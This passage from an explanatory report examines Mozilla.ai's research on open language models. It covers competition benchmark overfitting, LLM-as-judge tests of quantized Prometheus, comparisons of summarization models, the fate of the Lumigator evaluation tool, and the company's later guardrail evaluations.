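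GSM8K and MATH are the closest to a matched pair, since both test maths. The runner-up beat Birbal on GSM8K by 57% to 44% but lost on MATH by 7% to 12%. This may be a sign that the runner-up overfitted, but MATH is much harder, and the many maths problems Birbal trained on may have prepared it better.

There are also reasons to doubt that the true correlations are as low as they look:

- Only the stronger entries took the closed tests, 30 of 57 submissions in the 4090 track and 17 of 33 teams in the A100 track. Dropping the weak entries usually lowers a correlation, much as height says little about who is the best player within a professional basketball team.
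- The numbers are small. If the 4090 figure covers all 30 entries, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.3.
- Some closed scores may be faulty. Park and colleagues partly blame their fall in the ranking on several measures that came back as "NULL" instead of a number.
- The A100 scores look unstable. Saroufim and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.2 between that track's closed scores and its full scores, compared with 0.85 in the 4090 track. Since closed tasks make up two thirds of the final score, 0.2 is surprisingly low.

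Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, because the organisers saw it in individual entries and teams had a strong incentive to tune their models to the tasks they could see. The correlations alone cannot show how much of the gap it explains.

Other researchers have since run the kind of test that the competition lacked. Saroufim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues built a new benchmark to resemble GSM8K and used it to show overfitting on the original. NeurIPS now lists "leaderboard overfitting" and data contamination among the common concerns in its 2026 guidance for reviewers of proposed competitions.

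## What did Mozilla.ai's early research on open models find?

After the competition, Mozilla.ai studied how an ordinary company could choose an open model, adapt it and check that it works. In the first half of 2024 it published an argument for fine-tuning small models and two experiments, one on using a language model to grade other models and one on summarizing conversations.

The argument probably appeared between early March and mid-April 2024, and the experiments between mid-April and early June. These estimates are based on the order of posts in *Technical Content*, a list on Mozilla.ai's blog, and on when Mozilla reposted some of them.

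### Can cheap fine-tuning offset expensive training?

In *The cost of cutting-edge*, Mozilla.ai warned that if only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, they will control the technology and fewer outsiders will be able to contribute ideas. It proposed that other organisations fine-tune a small open model for one task. Such a model might beat a much larger general one at that task and would cost far less to run.

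The competition did not test this, because its entrants had to build general-purpose models. Mozilla.ai's main example was LoRA Land, for which Predibase fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 different tasks at about $8 each. The small models reportedly beat GPT-4 by 4–15% on certain tasks. Predibase sold fine-tuning services, so LoRA Land was an advertisement as well as an experiment. The $8 figure, like the organisers' cost estimates for the competition, leaves out the cost of collecting data and trying out settings.

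Even if the result is right, people who fine-tune a model still depend on the company that trained the base model and chose to publish it. Cheap fine-tuning therefore lets more people control how they use AI, but gives them much less control over how it develops.

Open models have since become stronger. The September edition of Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts them about four months behind closed ones. But none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so the secrecy that Mozilla.ai complained about in 2024 persists.

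### What was lm-buddy for?

The competition's organisers suggested LitGPT for fine-tuning and HELM for evaluation. Mozilla.ai found that these tools worked well enough for a single entry but were awkward for handling many models at once. It built lm-buddy to do both jobs in one system.

lm-buddy users described a job in a short configuration file and started it with one command. The job could run on a laptop or, through a program called Ray, across a cluster of machines. Fine-tuning jobs used Hugging Face's libraries, and evaluation jobs used either lm-evaluation-harness for benchmarks or a language model as the grader. lm-buddy also recorded each job's inputs and outputs, so users could trace which data and settings had produced a model. These records would have helped the staff keep track of the competition's many entries, but they would not have stopped an outside library or dataset from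 changing.

According to *Open Source in the Age of LLMs*, Mozilla.ai staff also improved lm-evaluation-harness by making it work with models on a user's own server, letting users approve datasets that run their own code, and adding tests.

### Offline and online evaluation

Mozilla.ai distinguished between offline and online evaluation, but its definitions varied. *Local LLM-as-judge evaluation with lm-buddy, Prometheus and llamafile* defines offline evaluation as testing a model on academic benchmarks, and online evaluation as testing a product that uses the model, often by grading its answers by hand. The later post *Let's build an app for evaluating LLMs* limits online evaluation to cases where customers are using the product and the developer can observe their reactions. An employee who grades a chatbot's answers before launch is doing online evaluation under the earlier definition but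 not the later one.

The LLM-as-judge post states that offline results often fail to predict online ones, and that Mozilla.ai had seen this in both the competition and its internal work. The competition can't have shown this, because it used only benchmarks and had no products or users. It showed that scores on some benchmarks poorly predicted scores on others. Any evidence about products must come from the internal work, which the post does not describe.

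Grading a language model's answers by hand is slow. A cheaper method, called LLM-as-judge, is to have another language model grade them. Many developers used GPT-4 for this and had to pay OpenAI for every grade. Mozilla.ai instead tried Prometheus, an open model that its developers had made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to grade text.

Each prompt to Prometheus has four parts. In one of the post's examples, they are:

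1. The instruction that the tested model received. A user has asked which of four words (tyre, steering wheel, car, engine) does not belong, and now wants a replacement that does.
2. The tested model's response, which suggests "brakes" and gives no reason.
3. A reference answer that would earn full marks. It also suggests brakes, and explains that they are part of a car, like the other items.
4. A rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 requires. This one asks for a plausible example and a reasonable explanation.

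Prometheus then writes feedback and ends with a whole-number score. How useful that score is depends on the rubric. Under this one, an example without an explanation should earn a 2, even though the user had asked only for a word and might have been happy with the answer.

### Did a smaller judge give the same grades?

In Mozilla.ai's tests, the original Prometheus used up to 74 GB of memory, far more than a laptop or gaming card has. Its 13 billion weights take up only about 26 GB at 16 bits, so the server software had probably reserved much of the 74 GB as working space. To reduce memory use, Mozilla.ai tried quantized versions with llamafile, a Mozilla project that packs a model and the software to run it into a single file.

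The test used the Vicuna benchmark, which here consisted of 320 prompts. Each version of Prometheus graded every prompt three times, and the author compared the average scores using Pearson correlation. For two judges' scores x and y, the formula is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the judges' average scores. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on how strict each judge is, so if one judge scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly.

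| Version of Prometheus | Maximum memory | Correlation with the original | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 GB | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 8-bit | 16.3 GB | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 5-bit | 11.7 GB | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2-bit | 7.9 GB | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The 0.78 in the top row comes from comparing two runs of the original model. Prometheus does not always score the same answer the same way, so 0.78 is roughly the best result a compressed version could be expected to get. The 8-bit version almost reached it, which suggests that compression to 8 bits did little harm. The 5-bit version lost some consistency and the 2-bit version lost a lot.

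The correlations with GPT-4 are harder to interpret. With 320 prompts, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.1, so the 8-bit version's apparent advantage over the original may well be due to chance. A low correlation also doesn't show which judge is wrong.

A second experiment compared Prometheus's grades with those of Mozilla.ai's staff. The staff hand-graded answers from several models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Falcon, to questions that required using retrieved documents. Prometheus then graded the same answers with a custom rubric. The staff's grades correlated at 0.73 with those from the original Prometheus and at 0.70 with those from the 5-bit version. This is the most encouraging result in the post, because a company would mainly use a judge to replace its own staff's grading. But the author didn't report the number of answers or how closely two human graders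 agreed, so it's hard to say how good 0.73 is.

The original and the 5-bit version also correlated with each other at 0.90 here, compared with 0.68 on Vicuna. The 0.90 is higher than the original's agreement with itself in the first test. This is probably because the answers varied more in quality. If some answers are clearly good and others clearly bad, almost any competent judge will rank them similarly. A judge that can distinguish GPT-4 from Falcon might still be little help in choosing between two similar models, which is probably the more common problem.

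### What did the grading cost?

The Vicuna test took 1 hour 20 minutes with the original Prometheus on a rented 80 GB A100 and cost $2.95. With the 5-bit version on a 16 GB Quadro RTX 5000, it took 1 hour 46 minutes and cost $1.64, 44% less.

Cheaper hardware did not always lower the total cost. Running the 5-bit version on 32 AMD processors cost $1.13 an hour, about half the A100's rate, but took over eight hours and cost $9.13 in total. An 8 GB card at $0.36 an hour needed the 2-bit version, which still did not fit completely. That run cost $1.62, two cents less than on the RTX 5000, and its grades were much less reliable. A MacBook Pro took 2 hours 45 minutes and needed no rented hardware.

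The comparison may be unfair to the A100. It ran vLLM, server software that can answer many requests at once, but the reported speed of 44 tokens a second looks more like the speed of handling one request at a time. Sending requests in parallel might have made the A100 the cheapest option.

The author cautioned that a judge's performance depends on the rubric and on how well the judge handles unfamiliar material. The author had only partly worked out how to check the judge's grades, and human grades were still the most trustworthy.

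### Did small models really summarize better?

Mozilla.ai chose summarization as the first task for its planned product because the companies it interviewed often needed it. In *On model selection for text summarization*, it compared models for summarizing conversations such as Slack threads. It concluded that older, smaller models did better than newer, larger LLMs.

Most of the small models were encoder-decoders, in which one part reads the whole text and another writes the output. Mistral-7B has only a decoder, which continues whatever text it receives. The metrics compared each summary with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two share, and METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. Its precision is low if the summary contains material that isn't in the reference, and its recall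 is low if the summary leaves out material that is.

| Model and what it was fine-tuned for | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer (meeting summaries) | 0.216 | 0.315 | 0.846 | 0.878 |
| T5 (news summaries) | 0.197 | 0.318 | 0.835 | 0.874 |
| Falconsai (general summaries) | 0.174 | 0.284 | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Pegasus (very short news summaries) | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.861 | 0.844 |
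| Mistral-7B (nothing) | 0.119 | 0.273 | 0.786 | 0.873 |

The comparison was badly unequal. Mozilla.ai's text discusses the instruct version of Mistral, but the results table lists Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model. If the table is right, Mozilla.ai prompted a model with no instruction training to "summarize the following conversation" and compared it with four models that had been trained to summarize.

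The scores fit this explanation. Mistral's recall was about as good as T5's, but its precision was the worst of the five, as one would expect if it covered the main points and then kept writing. Mozilla.ai also reported that large models took about 30 seconds per summary on an A100 and often produced barely coherent text. Prometheus generated 44 tokens a second on the same type of card. At that speed, a model would write about 1,300 tokens in 30 seconds, many times the length of a normal summary. Mistral may have run more slowly, but rambling would explain both the long generation time and the barely coherent text.

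Another problem, which Mozilla.ai acknowledged, is that these metrics reward summaries worded like the reference, when an equally good summary can use quite different words. Pegasus had by far the lowest METEOR score, yet the staff thought its summaries were the most natural to read, though not always informative. When a doctor referred a patient with breathing trouble to a lung specialist, Pegasus's summary said only that this was a recording of a conversation between a person and a doctor.

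The study gives companies that need summaries a reason to try a small specialised model before paying for a large one. It does not show that encoder-decoders are better than modern LLMs. To show that, Mozilla.ai would have needed to test the instruct version of Mistral, preferably after fine-tuning it on summaries too.

### A larger model and a different measure

Mozilla.ai returned to the question in *Evaluating DeepSeek V3 with Lumigator*, which it had published by 25 March 2025. It compared DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model of about 1.3 TB, with BART, an encoder-decoder model of 1.6 GB. Both summarized 500 conversations from the DialogSum dataset.

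DeepSeek scored higher on every measure, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.342 against 0.265 and a combined BERTScore of 0.888 against 0.867. Mozilla.ai at first considered the BERTScore difference too small to justify using a model roughly 800 times the size. But BERTScore tends to give models similar scores. In the 2024 comparison, the best and worst of the five models were only 0.035 apart, so a gap of 0.021 may be quite large.

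In one example, BERTScore barely separated an incomplete summary from a complete one. In the original conversation, two friends arrange to go to the gym, argue about which muscles to train and finally agree. BART copied a few lines from the middle, leaving out the invitation and the agreement, and scored 0.878. DeepSeek described the whole exchange in one sentence and scored 0.888.

Mozilla.ai then added G-Eval, a form of LLM-as-judge, which produced much larger gaps. DeepSeek scored 0.813 for fluency and 0.775 for consistency with the conversation, while BART scored 0.381 and 0.431. These scores seem closer to how a reader of the gym example would judge the models. But Mozilla.ai did not check them against human grades, and a language model may just give higher scores to the writing style of other language models.

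The result weakens the 2024 conclusion that newer LLMs summarize worse. DeepSeek V3 had the advantages of instruction training and a prompt that asked for at most two sentences, both of which Mistral seems to have lacked. It was also nearly 100 times Mistral's size. Neither study tested a 7B model with instruction training, which many companies would find the most practical option.

### Why did Mozilla.ai move from fine-tuning to evaluation?

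Mozilla.ai interviewed people at 35 organisations, including startups, large companies and government bodies, about how they used language models. It described the results in *Uncovering GenAI Trends*, which Mozilla reposted on 10 June 2024. Many interviewees found evaluation difficult and time-consuming, worried about privacy, and wanted models they could reuse and customise. Some avoided fine-tuning because it seemed complex and expensive.

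To avoid its own biases, Mozilla.ai gave 18,481 words of interview notes to three small models on a laptop, asked each for ten key points and looked for common themes. A critique on tante.cc, which an aggregator summarised as *Mozilla.ai did what?* (2024), objected that this adds the models' biases to those of the people who wrote the notes. The objection seems right. The summaries also conflict in places. According to Llama 3's summary, startups prefer to stay with one provider such as OpenAI, but according to Phi-3's, they prefer to switch to open-source options. Nobody reported how many of the 35 organisations held either view. The finding that evaluation is hard is believable mainly because it matches the experience of Mozilla.ai and the competition's organisers.

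The interviews probably reinforced a decision that Mozilla.ai was already making. The code repository for Lumigator, Mozilla.ai's evaluation product, dates from 18 March 2024, according to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The developers later explained that their own needs had shifted from fine-tuning to evaluation. In September 2024 Mozilla.ai archived lm-buddy, after Lumigator had taken over its functions.

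### What happened to Lumigator?

Lumigator was a free application for comparing language models on a user's own data. The user uploaded a file of texts, ideally with reference summaries, and chose some models. Lumigator ran the models and scored their summaries with ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore. If the user had no reference summaries, Lumigator could generate them with another model. A high score then meant only that a summary resembled that model's work.

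In *Introducing Lumigator*, which Mozilla reposted on 3 October 2024, Mozilla.ai planned a general release for January 2025. *Lumigator is here!*, published shortly before a live demonstration on 5 February, still described a first alpha version. In *evaluating LLMs made simple*, a talk that same week, Eynard (2025) quoted a data scientist who had tried a few models and then chosen GPT-4 because it "seemed like the safest bet". Lumigator was for people like this, who needed evidence but had little time. But it relied at first on offline metrics, which Mozilla.ai had warned might not predict how well a product would work.

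Lumigator later gained translation and LLM-as-judge scores, but development seems to have stopped in 2025. ecosyste.ms recorded the last code change on 14 July 2025, when its developers still described Lumigator as early-stage. *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*, the company's review of 2025, discusses Lumigator mostly in the past tense and gives more attention to tools for AI agents. The company no longer lists Lumigator among its products or open-source tools.

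One of Mozilla.ai's main products now is Otari, which lets organisations switch between models and track their spending on them. *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari* (Rein, 2026) reported 98 projects from a hackathon that autumn.

Mozilla.ai still works on evaluation, but now mostly on guardrails, which check an AI system's inputs or outputs against a policy. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three guardrails on English and Farsi scenarios, including one about an Iranian asylum seeker whose parents want to send money abroad. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, about a 2026 conference, announced further tests in Farsi and Spanish. Mozilla.ai also publishes guardrail benchmark scores in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, where its software treats two scores as comparable only if they match in certain ways, such as using the same version of a dataset. Within the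 company's own guardrail library, this rule addresses its 2024 complaint about incomparable scores.
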